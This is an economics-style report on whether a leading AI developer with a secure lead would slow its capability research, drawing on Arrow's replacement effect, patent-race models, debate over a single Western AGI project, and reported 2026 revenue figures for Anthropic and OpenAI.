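# Whether an incumbent AI leader's slower capability push would itself reduce risk

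## What does the argument claim, and what must be true for it to hold?

Frontier AI developers are the few companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, which can write text and program code, answer questions and carry out longer tasks on a computer. Many researchers fear that a future model could cause a catastrophe, either because people misuse it or because its developer loses control of it. Proposals to lower that risk often aim to slow development by law or treaty, but part of the slowdown might happen without either. Kenneth Arrow argued in 1962 that a firm already earning monopoly profits gains less from the next innovation than a newcomer does. If that holds for AI, a developer with a comfortable lead might develop new models more slowly, and the rest of the field might slow down too.

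In this report, the frontier is the highest capability level that any developer has reached at a given time. The incumbent is the developer that now leads and profits from leading. Its lead is its distance from the nearest rival, measured in months of progress at the normal pace. If the lead is six months, the nearest rival would need six months at that pace to reach the incumbent's current level.

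### What developers do with their computing power

A frontier developer hires researchers, gathers data, and buys or rents computing power in the form of very large numbers of specialised chips in data centres. It uses some of these chips to run finished models for paying customers, some for capability research, and the rest for safety research. Capability research covers small experiments with new methods and big training runs, in which a program adjusts billions of numbers inside a model until the model performs well. Safety research covers testing models for dangerous abilities, trying to make them do what their developers intend (alignment), and studying how they work inside. The two kinds of research overlap, since a method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably also makes it a better product.

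The split between research costs and running costs matters a good deal here. Allan Dafoe's 2018 research agenda, *AI Governance*, listed the ratio of the two among the quantities that researchers should learn to predict, because it affects how widely a new system spreads and who is likely to innovate. Dafoe is a social scientist whom the careers organisation 80,000 Hours introduces as director of frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind and founding director of the Centre for the Governance of AI.

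In a hypothetical example, a developer gives 50 of every 100 chips to customers, 45 to capability research and 5 to safety research. If it takes 15 chips away from capability research, its capability push (the effort and computing power it puts into making stronger models) falls by a third. The effect on safety depends on where those 15 chips go. Safety research still has 5 chips if the developer uses the 15 to serve more customers, but it has 20, four times as many, if the developer gives them to safety researchers.

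### The four links

The argument runs as follows:

1. A developer with a secure lead gains less from the next advance than a close competitor would.
2. Because it gains less, it pushes capabilities more slowly.
3. Because the leader pushes more slowly, the frontier moves more slowly.
4. A slower frontier carries less total risk.

Any of these links can fail while the others hold. A leader might expect little extra profit from a stronger model and build it anyway, out of scientific ambition or because its investors expect it to. It might slow down, only for a rival to pass it and advance the frontier at the old pace. Or the frontier might slow without anyone using the extra months to make the next model safer. If each link has an 80 percent chance of holding, given that the earlier ones hold, the whole chain has only about a 41 percent chance.

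Total risk is the chance that a catastrophe occurs at some point during a given period. It differs from the hazard, which is the rate per month at which a catastrophe occurs, given that none has occurred yet. With a hazard of 1 percent a month, the chance of getting through one month safely is 0.99, and the chance of getting through twelve is 0.99 to the twelfth power, or about 0.89. The total risk over the year is therefore about 11 percent.

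The same arithmetic shows why the last link is not obvious. Suppose the year in question is the time from today's models to some later, well-understood stage, and a slower frontier stretches it to two years. If the hazard stays at 1 percent a month, the chance of catastrophe along the way rises to about 21 percent. Slowing down lowers the total risk only if something else improves in the meantime. The main candidate is safety learning, the build-up of knowledge that lowers the hazard at later capability levels. In this example, the monthly hazard would have to fall by half to keep the total risk the same.

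People disagree widely about how much such learning costs. The easy view described in *AI Governance* is that developers can prevent catastrophe for perhaps 1 to 10 percent of the cost of building a system. The middle view is 10 to 100 percent, and the hardest is more than 100 percent. The agenda also describes the position that two years of work with the finished system would be enough to make it safe, and that without those two years the task would be almost impossible. Someone who holds that position has a strong reason to want a slower frontier once that system exists, and much less reason to care about the pace before then.

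The main objection to the argument is that a leader that slows down gives its rivals time to catch up, and the rival that catches up may be less careful. Losing the lead to such a rival could raise the risk even if the frontier had slowed for a while. A limit on the pace of capability research that binds every developer would largely avoid this problem, but the argument was attractive because the slowdown was not supposed to require one.

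### Three distinctions

A leader may slow down out of complacency, because the next advance would add little to its profits, or out of restraint, in order to lower risk. From outside, the two can look alike for a while, since both lengthen the gap between one generation of models and the next. They should differ in what the developer does with the time and in how long they last. Complacency should end as soon as a rival threatens the profits, whereas restraint might survive that threat, unless the developer decides that a careless rival would be worse. Arrow's reasoning predicts complacency but gives no reason to expect restraint, though restraint is easier for a complacent leader than for one fighting for its position.

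The argument also requires the lead to be secure, meaning that rivals are unlikely to close it soon, whatever the leader does. Only a leader that can relax without losing its place has the weak incentive described in the first link. A twelve-month lead is wide, but it isn't secure if a rival is about to switch on three times as much computing power, can steal the leader's model, or can copy most of the leader's methods once it sees that they work. If every rival has run out of money, even a six-month lead might be quite secure.

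A developer can slow its releases without slowing its development. It can finish a model and keep it for internal use, perhaps to help with its own research. Customers may then see nothing new for a year even though the frontier, which is defined by what developers have built rather than what they sell, has advanced. A developer without close competitors has less need to release its best model, so a lack of new products is weak evidence that a secure leader has slowed its research.

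### Dafoe on competitive pressure

In a forum discussion about AI governance, Dafoe explains why a leader might relax. If p(x, y) is the probability that a developer wins the contest when it invests x and its rival invests y, he treats the competitive pressure on that developer as ∂p/∂x, the rate at which p rises with x while y stays fixed. This rate is zero if the contest is a pure lottery, because effort changes nothing. It is close to zero for a developer so far ahead or behind that more effort would hardly change its chances. It can be very high when the two developers are level and investment improves performance.

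In an invented example, the prize is worth 100 billion dollars and each developer is considering whether to spend one billion more. If two developers are level, the extra billion might raise the spender's chance of winning from 50 to 60 percent, which is worth 10 billion in expectation, so both spend it. If one developer is far ahead, the extra billion might raise its chance from 97 to 97.5 percent, which is worth half a billion, less than it would spend, so it doesn't spend the money.

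This mechanism differs from Arrow's, although both bear on the argument's first link. Arrow's result concerns how much a firm gains from an advance when it already has something to lose, whereas Dafoe's account concerns how much effort changes who gets there first. A leader could value the next advance highly for its own sake even if extra effort would barely change its chance of winning. It could also have little to gain from the advance and still feel strong pressure because a rival is a month behind.

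The slope is defined with the rival's investment held fixed, and this seems to me the delicate part.

If the leader slows down, the gap shrinks, which gives the rival more reason to try and moves the contest back towards the steep part of the curve. The leader's reduced urgency lasts only if the flat part of the curve is long enough that the contest stays on it despite the slowdown. A lead is secure if it meets this condition.

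Dafoe also explained why less pressure might be good. When one developer raises its chance of winning, it lowers somebody else's, so developers together invest more in winning, and less in everything else they value, than would be best for all of them. He thought this could happen even when a developer endangers only itself, and that it gets much worse when the danger falls on outsiders. A critic in the same discussion objected that competition often improves safety, since people pay extra for safer cars and baby products. Dafoe accepted that competition rewards safety measures that help a developer win, but he worried about the ones that do nothing for performance.

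### One Western project or several?

The closest thing to a direct debate on the argument concerns a more extreme case. In *Should there be just one western AGI project?* (December 2024), Davidson and Hadshar asked what would change if the United States merged its projects to build artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly a system that matches people across most intellectual work), or closed all but the leading one. The surviving project would have no Western rival. It would also answer in large part to a government, so Arrow's reasoning about profits applies only loosely, while Dafoe's reasoning about pressure applies rather better.

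Davidson and Hadshar expected less racing within the West, but perhaps not a lot less, because teams inside one project can race each other and regulation could reduce racing between several projects without merging them. Competition also has benefits, since rivals scrutinise each other's systems and publish safety work to look responsible. Davidson and Hadshar held that a bigger American lead over China weakens the incentive to race. They thought this more likely to hold if the winner takes nearly everything, the parties act rationally, and the lead they perceive is the lead they have. They also concluded that speeding up now could reduce racing later, because it builds a lead that the leader can then use to go slowly. This conclusion is in tension with the four links. A developer could use it to justify almost any capability push, but the push helps only if the developer later slows down.

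They left open whether a single project would itself be slower. Pooling all the computing power would speed it up, while bureaucracy, fewer competing ideas and Chinese countermeasures such as a blockade of Taiwan would slow it down. China might respond with a merger of its own. A government that had centralised the work to beat China might find it politically harder to pause at the crucial time, even with a larger lead.

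One commenter thought this missed the most important point, that centralisation would probably slow capability progress massively. Another asked whether centralisation had slowed the American nuclear programme. The first replied that the Manhattan Project replaced almost no earlier Western effort, so it shows the effect of starting the work rather than of centralising it. They thought nuclear fusion was a better comparison, because many projects learned quickly in the 1960s and progress slowed to a crawl after the field centralised. Others disagreed about why fusion slowed. One account was that it had to wait for better magnets, materials and electronics, and that the field centralised because the problem was so hard. The other was that supporters of one large reactor design won the funding for about half a century and left too little for the alternatives. The commenters didn't resolve this,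 and a single disputed case from another field couldn't have established whether centralisation would slow AI progress.

More useful, I think, is the way the two sides scored the same effect.

Davidson and Hadshar had counted bureaucracy against a single project because it might shrink the lead over China, but the commenter saw the delay as an advantage because it would leave more time to solve alignment. One of the pair called that position reasonable but did not favour a slowdown that makes a project less competent in general, since competent work on the right problems is needed when AI becomes dangerous. The disagreement depends on the difference between complacency and restraint, and bureaucracy here corresponds to complacency.

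Another part of the debate concerned the number of projects, not their speed. One commenter compared building an AGI to drawing a ball from an urn that contains some catastrophic ones. If each project has an independent 5 percent risk of producing a dangerously misaligned system, the risk that at least one of five projects does so is about 23 percent, even if none of them hurries. The commenter thought that a careful project would not help much by finishing three months before a careless one, because destroying is easier than defending. The reply was that one good project might make the others safer by finding and sharing an alignment method, producing convincing evidence of the danger, or showing that safe development can be profitable. The commenter doubted that companies would give such valuable secrets to competitors.

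The urn argument is awkward for an incumbent, because a secure lead doesn't reduce the number of projects unless the rivals behind it give up, and some of those rivals may be the careless ones. A later contributor who had defended the post still preferred two projects to one, but thought two were probably better than six.

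## Why would a secure leader gain less from the next advance?

The first link comes from Kenneth Arrow's *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (1962). Arrow argued that a market economy invests too little in invention, because research is risky and an inventor can rarely charge everyone who uses a discovery. In a few pages on monopoly, he added another reason, which is that a monopolist has a weaker incentive to invent than a competitive firm. Arrow counted this as a loss to society, but those who apply his reasoning to frontier AI see a possible benefit in it, because they worry about catastrophes, which his model leaves out.

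Arrow compared two markets in which someone invents a cheaper way to make an existing product. In the monopolised market, a single firm makes the product, and only that firm can invent. In the competitive market, many firms sell at cost, and an inventor charges them a royalty on each unit they make by the new method. Arrow ignored the risk that someone would copy the invention without paying. He thought a new product was not a very different case, so the reasoning can carry over to a better AI model.

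### Small and drastic inventions

Suppose a monopolist can sell Q units at a price of P = 100 − Q, and each unit costs 60 to make. It does best by selling 20 units at 80, which earns it 20 on each unit and 400 in all. If an invention cuts the unit cost to 50, the monopolist does best by selling 25 units at 75. Its profit rises to 625, so the invention is worth 225 to it.

In the competitive market, the price before the invention is 60, and buyers purchase 40 units. The inventor can charge a royalty of at most 10 per unit, because firms would return to the old method if it were higher. At that royalty, the price and quantity stay the same, and the inventor collects 400.

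If the invention cuts the unit cost much further, to 10, the old method no longer limits what the inventor can charge, because a monopolist would charge 55 and the old method costs 60. Economists call such an advance a drastic innovation. The inventor sets a royalty of 45, the firms sell 45 units at 55, and the inventor collects 2,025. A monopolist with the same invention would also earn 2,025, but it was already earning 400, so it gains only 1,625.

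| Unit cost after the invention | Monopolist's gain | Inventor's gain | Difference | Monopolist's gain as a share of the inventor's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 59 | 20.25 | 40 | 19.75 | 51% |
| 50 | 225 | 400 | 175 | 56% |
| 30 | 825 | 1,200 | 375 | 69% |
| 10 | 1,625 | 2,025 | 400 | 80% |

With small inventions, the monopolist gains less mainly because it keeps output low to hold the price up, so it saves on fewer units. With a drastic one, the monopolist and the inventor end up with equal profits, so their gains differ by exactly the 400 that the monopolist was already earning. Part of the monopolist's new profit only replaces its old one, which is why this is called the replacement effect. Arrow proved that the difference between the two gains grows with the size of the invention until it equals the old profit, and then stops growing. He also proved that the ratio of the inventor's gain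 to the monopolist's keeps shrinking, so the old profit matters less, relative to the gains, as inventions get larger.

Arrow defined a monopoly as a firm protected by barriers that keep others out. He wrote that a temporary monopoly, perhaps won by an earlier invention, was "more nearly competitive than monopolistic" if newcomers could still enter with their own inventions. By that definition, an AI developer that has the best model but cannot stop others from building a better one is closer to a competitive firm than to a monopolist. The argument that a secure leader gains less from the next advance therefore applies only if the leader can largely keep rivals out, however wide its lead.

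### From a smaller gain to a later advance

Arrow's result concerns the size of the gain, not when a firm innovates. Ruble (2017) added timing in a preliminary draft, *Competition, innovation incentives and the ex ante conservation of capital*. In his model, a firm owns an idea whose development cost changes at random, and it chooses when to pay that cost. The firm does best to wait until the cost has fallen to a certain fraction of the gain. That fraction is the same for a monopolist and a competitive firm, so the monopolist, which gains less, waits for a lower cost.

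Suppose the cost of developing the invention starts too high for either firm and then falls steadily by half each year. Under Ruble's rule, the monopolist would invest in the invention that cuts unit cost from 60 to 50 about ten months after the competitive firm would, and in the drastic invention about four months after. These delays depend entirely on the assumed fall in cost, but they show that even the weaker effect, for the drastic invention, could matter if the leader really were a monopolist.

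Ruble also found an exception. If patents expire or rivals can imitate, a monopolist may value a new idea more than a competitive firm does, provided the idea is still expensive to develop. This is more likely in fast-growing, highly volatile markets such as AI. However, the monopolist values the idea more because it can wait until development is cheap, while the competitive firm has to hurry before somebody else copies it. So the exception is no reason to expect the monopolist to develop the idea sooner.

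### What profit does a new AI model replace?

Arrow subtracts the monopolist's old profit in full because the monopolist would keep earning it forever without the invention. An AI developer can't count on that. If π is its present profit, Π its profit after a drastic advance, and s the share of π it would keep without advancing, the leader gains Π − sπ, while a newcomer gains Π. Arrow's monopolist has s = 1. In the drastic example, if the leader would keep only a quarter of its 400, its gain rises from 1,625 to 1,925, or 95 percent of the newcomer's. Competition that erodes old profits also gives the leader a separate reason to innovate first, because a monopoly earns more than two competing firms combined. Economists call this the efficiency effect.

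Falling prices suggest that s is low. According to Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic's record IPO faces some big questions*, the financial research firm Morningstar found that the price of processing a fixed amount of text at a fixed level of performance fell from $17 at the end of 2024 to 50 cents in late 2026. A developer that stopped improving at the end of 2024 would have to process 34 times as much text to earn the same revenue. Its running costs would have fallen too, so its profit might not have fallen as fast as its price. But openly downloadable models trail closed ones by only about four months on average, according to the research institute Epoch AI, so a developer that stood still would soon be competing with products that anyone can run.

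The clearest figures on how long a model keeps selling come from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. More than 80 percent of its revenue in the latest quarter came from models less than six months old, according to a Hürriyet Daily News report on its October 2026 prospectus for a public share sale. This figure can be read in two ways. Customers who drop an old Claude model for a new one replace one Anthropic sale with another, as Arrow described. But many of them might have left for a competitor if the new model had not come out, in which case Anthropic would have lost those sales anyway.

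Anthropic favours the second reading. It told investors that its success depends largely on continuing to develop the most capable models, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. In an earlier draft, it said it needed a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of new models to stay competitive, as The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks* reported. Companies list almost every conceivable danger in a prospectus, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so these warnings deserve less weight than the sales figures.

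### Has revenue grown, or has it only been replaced?

Total revenue has grown very fast, whereas it would have stayed roughly flat if new models had only replaced old ones. The figures below are annualised, meaning they project revenue from a short recent period over a whole year.

OpenAI's annualised revenue rose from $6 billion in 2024 to more than $20 billion in 2025, according to The Business Times' *OpenAI CFO says annualised revenue crosses US$20 billion in 2025* (2026). By September 2026 it had reached roughly $50 billion. According to Business Today's *OpenAI revenue correction exposes $20 billion estimate gap* (2026), earlier estimates had put it at $70 billion because investors had applied Anthropic's way of counting revenue to OpenAI, which counts differently.

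Anthropic started lower and grew faster. It reported run-rate revenue of about 9 billion dollars at the end of 2025, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic's run-rate revenue skyrockets past USD 30 billion mark* (2026). Fortune (2026) gave 47 billion for May, and EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026) gave 81 billion for the end of October. The two companies together went from about 29 billion at the end of 2025 to well over 100 billion by the autumn. Even allowing for their different methods of counting revenue, this growth can't have come merely from taking each other's customers.

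Existing customers account for much of the growth. According to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026), a group of customers who spent 100 dollars on Claude a year earlier now spends about 900, after subtracting the spending lost from those who left or cut back. So even if these customers moved from old models to new ones, they bought far more after the move.

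It is harder to tell how much of this growth came from better models. OpenAI's computing capacity roughly tripled in 2025, from 0.6 to 1.9 gigawatts, and its revenue rose by about the same factor, so a shortage of chips may have limited its sales as much as the quality of its models did. Many businesses were also only starting to use AI, and might have bought more of it even without better models. However, Financial Express' *OpenAI’s annualised revenue crosses $40 billion as AI growth accelerates* (2026) attributed part of OpenAI's growth to strong demand for its coding software, while the company was cutting some of its prices. Anthropic says that each new version of Claude has raised its sales, but it said this to people it was seeking money from, which gave it a reason to exaggerate.

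Anthropic's revenue grew by 145 percent in the second quarter of 2026 but by only about 45 percent in the third. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a commentary on the prospectus, Zvi Mowshowitz attributed the slowdown partly to a period in which Claude models compared less well with their rivals, and he expected a strong fourth quarter because of a new model, Claude Opus 5.5. The October figure of 81 billion fits his prediction, since third-quarter revenue of 16.96 billion comes to about 68 billion a year. This evidence is rough because it covers one company over a few months, and Mowshowitz also mentions claims that customers use less AI in the summer. If he is right about the cause, though, sales depend on being better than the competition, and a leader that paused would lose revenue soon after its rivals caught up.

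### How large is the prize?

In the example, the monopolist's gain rose from 56 to 80 percent of the inventor's only because the prize grew while the old profit stayed at 400. So the next question is how large a frontier developer's prize is compared with what it already earns.

Anthropic's revenue is a better guide than its operating profit to what it has to lose. It had an operating profit of 974 million dollars in the second quarter of 2026 and an operating loss of 567 million in the third, according to Financial Express, so by that measure it has almost nothing to replace. But operating profit is what remains after research spending, which a complacent leader would cut. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Narrows Revenue Gap With OpenAI Ahead of Its IPO* (2026) reports that Anthropic took in 1.70 dollars for every dollar it spent on computing in the third quarter, and that spending includes the computing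 used to develop models. If it stopped training and its customers stayed, it could turn a large part of its revenue into profit.

PYMNTS also gives a 2028 revenue target of $190 to $200 billion, about 2.4 times the October figure. If profits grow in proportion to revenue, the prize would also be about 2.4 times present profits. The table applies the formula above to a prize of that size, to one barely larger than present profits, and to one ten times present profits.

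| Profit after the advance | Leader's gain as a share of a newcomer's, if all present profit would last | The same, if only a quarter would last |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 times present profit | 9% | 77% |
| 2.4 times | 58% | 90% |
| 10 times | 90% | 98% |

If the prize is ten times present profits, the effect is small whatever happens to the old profits. People who expect AI to do a large share of all paid work expect a prize at least that large. The 2028 target is not large enough by itself to make the effect small. A leader that could keep all its present income without another advance would gain only 58 percent as much as a newcomer, close to the figure for the small invention in Arrow's example. The target also depends on several generations of models, and the gain from the next one is presumably smaller. For a prize of this size, the effect is small only because the old profits would not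 last long anyway.

Estimates of the prize vary widely. In the autumn of 2026, investors expected Anthropic to be worth around $1.3 trillion, down from talk of $2 trillion in August, while the research firm New Constructs valued it at $150 billion. If the lower figure is right, the prize is much smaller and the replacement effect is stronger, so someone who thinks AI is overvalued has more reason to expect a secure leader to relax.

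Commitments to suppliers, however, give a leader more reason to pursue the next advance. EconoTimes reports that Anthropic has signed purchase and lease agreements worth 900.9 billion dollars, nearly all for computing, and expects to incur 451.6 billion of this by the end of 2030. That averages more than 100 billion a year, well above its October revenue of 81 billion. Arrow subtracts the profit a company would earn without the advance from the profit it would earn with it, so a bill due in both cases cancels out. The bills still matter here because a company that would go bankrupt on flat revenue has no lasting profit to protect. Also, once a developer has paid for its chips, a training run costs it only what the chips could have earned elsewhere. Anthropic can cancel some of the contracts, including a large one with SpaceX from 2027, so it is under somewhat less pressure than if it were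 bound to the full amount.

### Gains without new sales

A stronger model can also help its developer build the next one by writing code, running experiments and finding ways to train or serve models with fewer chips. Suppose a developer spends 10 billion dollars a year on research and a new model makes that research 20 percent more productive. The developer can get the same results for about 8.3 billion, saving 1.7 billion a year, even if it never sells the model. This gain doesn't replace any existing sales, so Arrow's subtraction barely reduces it.

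Anthropic says better models have already made it faster and cheaper to develop and serve its technology, according to Hindustan Times' *Don’t expect supersize profits from Anthropic any time soon* (2026). Its computing spending fell from 251 percent of sales in the first quarter of 2025 to 48 percent in the second quarter of 2026, though most of that fall must reflect the growth of sales. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as a plan to "close the loop", so that AI increasingly does the research that produces its successors, and he says Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if it fails to do this. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* adds that AI cannot yet fully improve itself.

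The saving from a research assistant is worth having only if the developer wants further advances, so a leader that saw little value in the next several models would see little value in the assistant. A developer with a productive assistant could also cut its research staff and computing power and still advance at the old speed. Its capability push, as defined here, would then have slowed, but the frontier would not have. Help with research therefore weakens both the first link and the third.

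### What would restore the effect

Saturated demand is one of two changes that would bring a leader closer to Arrow's monopolist. If most customers found present models good enough, a better one would mostly replace its predecessor and add little revenue, as in the first row of the second table. Buyers are showing early signs of restraint. Hindustan Times reports that companies are watching their AI spending more closely and setting limits for their engineers, and Anthropic has warned that its growth could slow faster than it expects. But growth of 45 percent in a quarter would more than quadruple revenue if it lasted a year, so demand was far from saturated in late 2026.

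The other change is lock-in, where switching suppliers costs customers more than a better product is worth to them. The investment research firm PitchBook argued for it in *Anthropic* (2026), estimating that a lead on benchmarks, the standard tests of AI models, has a half-life of six to twelve months. Switching costs last longer, it argued, because customers have built Anthropic's coding tool deep into the systems they use to test and release software. If so, Anthropic could fall behind for a while and keep much of its income, and s would be closer to 1.

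Customers' behaviour only partly supports this. Muppidi and Hirsch (2026) reported in *Seven numbers that explain Anthropic’s business after IPO announcement* that many of Anthropic's customers have no long-term contract and can leave at any time. Five customers supplied about a quarter of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026. Meta and Microsoft, both large customers, have been urging their staff to use in-house tools instead. At Vercel, a platform that passes developers' requests to different models, open models handled more than half of all text in August, up from 13 percent in April. Anthropic still took nearly two-thirds of the money spent there, so the customers who left may have been mainly those with cheap, simple tasks.

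Even strong lock-in would not reproduce Arrow's comparison exactly, because it would reduce the newcomer's gain as well as the leader's. A newcomer with a better model would struggle to win customers who are tied to the leader. Both might then push more slowly, with rivals having little more reason to hurry than the leader.

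## When does a rival's threat make the leader push harder?

Arrow's monopolist could take its time because nobody else could make the invention. Richard Gilbert and David Newbery dropped that assumption in *Preemptive Patenting and the Persistence of Monopoly* (1982). In their model, a monopolist and a would-be entrant compete for a single patent, and the entrant can join the market only if it wins. Their article started a dispute among economists about whether such a threat makes an incumbent push harder than its challenger. Vickers's Oxford doctoral thesis, *Patent Races and Market Structure* (1985), sets out both sides.

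### Paying to keep a rival out

Profit figures from here on are annual. In the earlier example, a monopolist with a unit cost of 60 earns 400, and a method that cuts the cost to 50 would raise its profit to 625. If an entrant gets the method instead, and each firm then chooses how much to produce, the entrant sells 20 units and the incumbent sells 10. The price drops from 80 to 70, and the entrant earns 400 while the incumbent earns 100.

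If the entrant wins, the incumbent's profit will fall from 400 to 100, so the incumbent now compares 625 with 100. It would pay up to 525 a year to be first, compared with 225 without the threat. The entrant would pay up to 400. Gilbert and Newbery treated the race as an auction in which only the winner pays, so the incumbent outbids the entrant and keeps its monopoly, which economists call pre-emption.

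The result doesn't depend on these numbers. Let V be the value of the monopoly with the new method, and let V_I and V_C be what the incumbent and the challenger get if the challenger wins. By the efficiency effect, the monopoly is worth more than the two competing firms together, so V > V_I + V_C, or V − V_I > V_C. The table shows how strong the effect is for advances of different sizes.

| Unit cost with the new method | Most the incumbent would pay, with no rival | Most it would pay, with a rival | Most the entrant would pay |
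|---|---|---|---|
| 60 (no better than the old one) | 0 | 222 | 178 |
| 50 | 225 | 525 | 400 |
| 30 | 825 | 1,214 | 1,111 |
| 10 (drastic) | 1,625 | 2,025 | 2,025 |

The incumbent would pay 222 a year for a method no better than its own, purely to keep it from the entrant, and might then leave it unused. For a drastic advance, the incumbent would pay no more than the entrant, since whichever firm gets it takes the whole market. Even then, the entrant's threat raises what the incumbent would pay from 1,625 to 2,025, because it can no longer count on keeping its existing profit of 400.

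Fiercer competition after entry strengthens the effect. If the two firms competed on price instead of quantity, an entrant that got the 50-cost method first could charge just under 60 and take every customer. The incumbent would then earn nothing, so it would pay up to 625 to be first, while the entrant would still pay only 400.

Pre-emption is much harder when a challenger has several ways to enter the market. Vickers considered a market with N separate patents, each no better than the incumbent's technology but good enough to let a challenger enter. The incumbent must obtain all N patents to keep the challenger out, which is worthwhile only if V − V_I > N × V_C. In the top row of the table, the incumbent gains 222 by keeping the challenger out, so it would pay 178 to close one route but not 356 to close two.

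Several companies train frontier AI models with similar methods, and one company's success doesn't stop another from building an equally good model a few months later. An incumbent is therefore unlikely to keep rivals out by being first once. It may still want to be first to serve customers before rivals do, but it would have to be first again with every generation of models.

### When nobody knows who will succeed

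An auction leaves out the uncertainty of research, in which a firm can outspend its rival and still lose. Reinganum (1984), in *Uncertain Innovation and the Persistence of Monopoly*, added this uncertainty and reached the opposite conclusion, that the incumbent invests less than the challenger and wins the patent "less often than not".

Suppose the advance is drastic. The incumbent chooses a rate of innovation x and the entrant chooses a rate y, where a rate of 0.5 means an even flow of chances that would take two years on average to produce a success. Research at rate x costs c(x) a year. The cost is convex, meaning that each extra bit of speed costs more than the last. The incumbent earns its current profit π until somebody succeeds, the winner gets a monopoly worth V, and r is the interest rate. The race is then worth these amounts to the two firms:

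Incumbent: W_I = (xV + π − c(x)) / (r + x + y)

Entrant: W_C = (yV − c(y)) / (r + x + y)

A firm that speeds up is more likely to win V, but it spends more on research and gives up the value of the race sooner, since success ends the race. It does best to speed up until the marginal cost of speed, c′, equals V minus the value of the race. For the incumbent this means c′(x) = V − W_I, and for the entrant c′(y) = V − W_C.

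Vickers gives a short proof that x must be smaller than y. If x were at least as large as y, convex costs would imply that W_I is no larger than W_C. But the incumbent could copy the entrant's rate. It would then spend the same on research as the entrant, face a rival no faster than the one the entrant faces, and also collect π, so the race must be worth more to it than to the entrant, which is a contradiction. The entrant is therefore faster, and its chance of winning, y/(x + y), is above one half.

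This is the replacement effect again, here giving the incumbent a reason to let the race last longer. It complicates the argument about AI because the profit that makes the incumbent slower than its rival also makes it more likely than not to be displaced. Vickers notes that with n − 1 equal challengers, the incumbent's chance of making the advance is below 1/n, so a leader with five equal challengers would have less than a one-in-six chance of making it first.

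The next table illustrates the size of the difference in the cost-cutting market, with an interest rate of 10 percent and research costs of ax²/2, where a is 10,000 in the first row, 30,000 in the second and 337,500 in the third. When the advance isn't drastic, the incumbent also receives V_I if the entrant wins, so the first row adds yV_I to the numerator of the incumbent's formula and replaces the entrant's V with V_C.

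| Advance | Average wait until someone makes it | Incumbent's rate with no rival | Incumbent's rate with a rival | Rival's rate | Rival's chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost falls to 50 | 19 months | 0.13 | 0.32 | 0.30 | 48% |
| Cost falls to 10 | 13 months | 0.24 | 0.46 | 0.48 | 51% |
| Cost falls to 10, research much harder | 10 years | 0.040 | 0.045 | 0.051 | 53% |

With the smaller advance, the efficiency effect is strong enough to make the incumbent slightly faster than its rival. With the drastic advance, the incumbent is slower, but only by about 2 percent if someone is likely to succeed within about a year, because a year of the old profit is very little compared with a permanent monopoly. The gap widens to about 11 percent when the race lasts a decade, since the incumbent then has many more years of profit to protect.

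The incumbent pushes harder with a rival than without one in all three rows, and in the first two its rate roughly doubles or more. Reinganum's formulas give this result generally for drastic advances. A faster rival makes the race worth less to the incumbent, so the incumbent gives up less by ending it. Her incumbent is slower than the challenger but faster than it would be alone, and anyone citing her result as evidence that a secure leader relaxes has to keep these two comparisons separate.

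The assumption of a permanent prize favours speed. If the winner's monopoly lasted only two years and research were cheap enough for the wait to remain about 14 months, the incumbent would be about 13 percent slower than the entrant and would lose about 54 percent of the time. In *Innovation and Industry Evolution*, Reinganum also modelled a sequence of innovations in which each success brings a monopoly only until the next one, and each monopolist is soon replaced by a more inventive challenger. Dawid, Keoula and colleagues (2017) similarly found, in *Dynamic Investment Strategies and Leadership in Product Innovation*, that when firms can add a new product to an established market, the firm with the larger share of that market is less likely to introduce the product first.

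### Who moves first?

Gilbert and Newbery replied that Reinganum had changed the timing of the firms' choices as well as adding uncertainty. Their auction gives the same outcome as a game in which the incumbent first commits to a research budget and the challenger then responds. In Reinganum's model, the two choose at the same time. Gilbert and Newbery also showed that certainty alone doesn't guarantee pre-emption, by constructing an example without any uncertainty about research in which simultaneous choices make the challenger the more likely winner.

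They thought it natural for the incumbent to move first, since it is already in the market. Reinganum replied that the entrant could equally well move first, because an incumbent may not know that a challenger exists until the challenger has started investing. Vickers agreed that both uncertainty and the order of moves matter, and added that moving first is a handicap in the bidding version. In the example, an incumbent that bids first has to bid 400 to discourage the entrant. If the entrant bids first, it knows that the incumbent will outbid it, so it bids nothing and the incumbent wins for almost nothing.

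An incumbent can therefore be more eager to win than its rival and still spend very little. The rival knows how eager the incumbent is, and if it expects a response to any serious challenge, it may never make one. An outside observer would then see a leader that was barely trying.

The leader can deter rivals this way only if it can respond quickly or commit itself in advance. Long contracts for computing power, such as Anthropic's, are probably the closest thing to such a commitment in AI. They might discourage a small entrant, but they are less likely to discourage a rival that has made similar commitments. An AI developer that is already paying for chips will also want to use them, so it isn't obvious that this deterrence slows progress at the frontier.

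### Buying the advance instead

In *Comment on Gilbert and Newbery's "Preemptive patenting and the persistence of monopoly"*, Salant (1982) objected that pre-emption depends on an unstated assumption that the winner can't sell its patent. In the example, an entrant that wins the 50-cost method earns 400 and leaves the incumbent with 100, for a total of 500. A single firm holding both technologies would earn 625. The two can share the extra 125 if one sells out to the other.

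If they split it evenly, the incumbent pays the entrant 462.5 a year for the new method and keeps 162.5. Winning the race is then worth 462.5 to the incumbent, the difference between 625 and 162.5, and the same to the entrant. Because both have the same incentive to win, the firm that is better at research does. Salant concluded that an incumbent would never pre-empt a more efficient rival, since buying the result would be cheaper than producing it.

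Gilbert and Newbery answered that firms able to trade patents could also trade the means of research. An incumbent could buy its rival's better laboratory, or hire its staff, and still pre-empt the rival. Vickers thought their original argument held in the great majority of cases. Competition authorities would probably block a sale that restored a monopoly, and an experienced incumbent is often at least as good at research as its challengers.

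Salant's point still matters for AI because it gives a leader another reason to push less hard. A company with plenty of customers and a weak research programme could let rivals take the risks and then license the winning model or buy the company that made it. Its own push would be slower, but the pace of the frontier would depend on its rivals. The option is worth less when the likely winner is a large competitor that wants to serve the customers itself, or when the authorities would block the deal.

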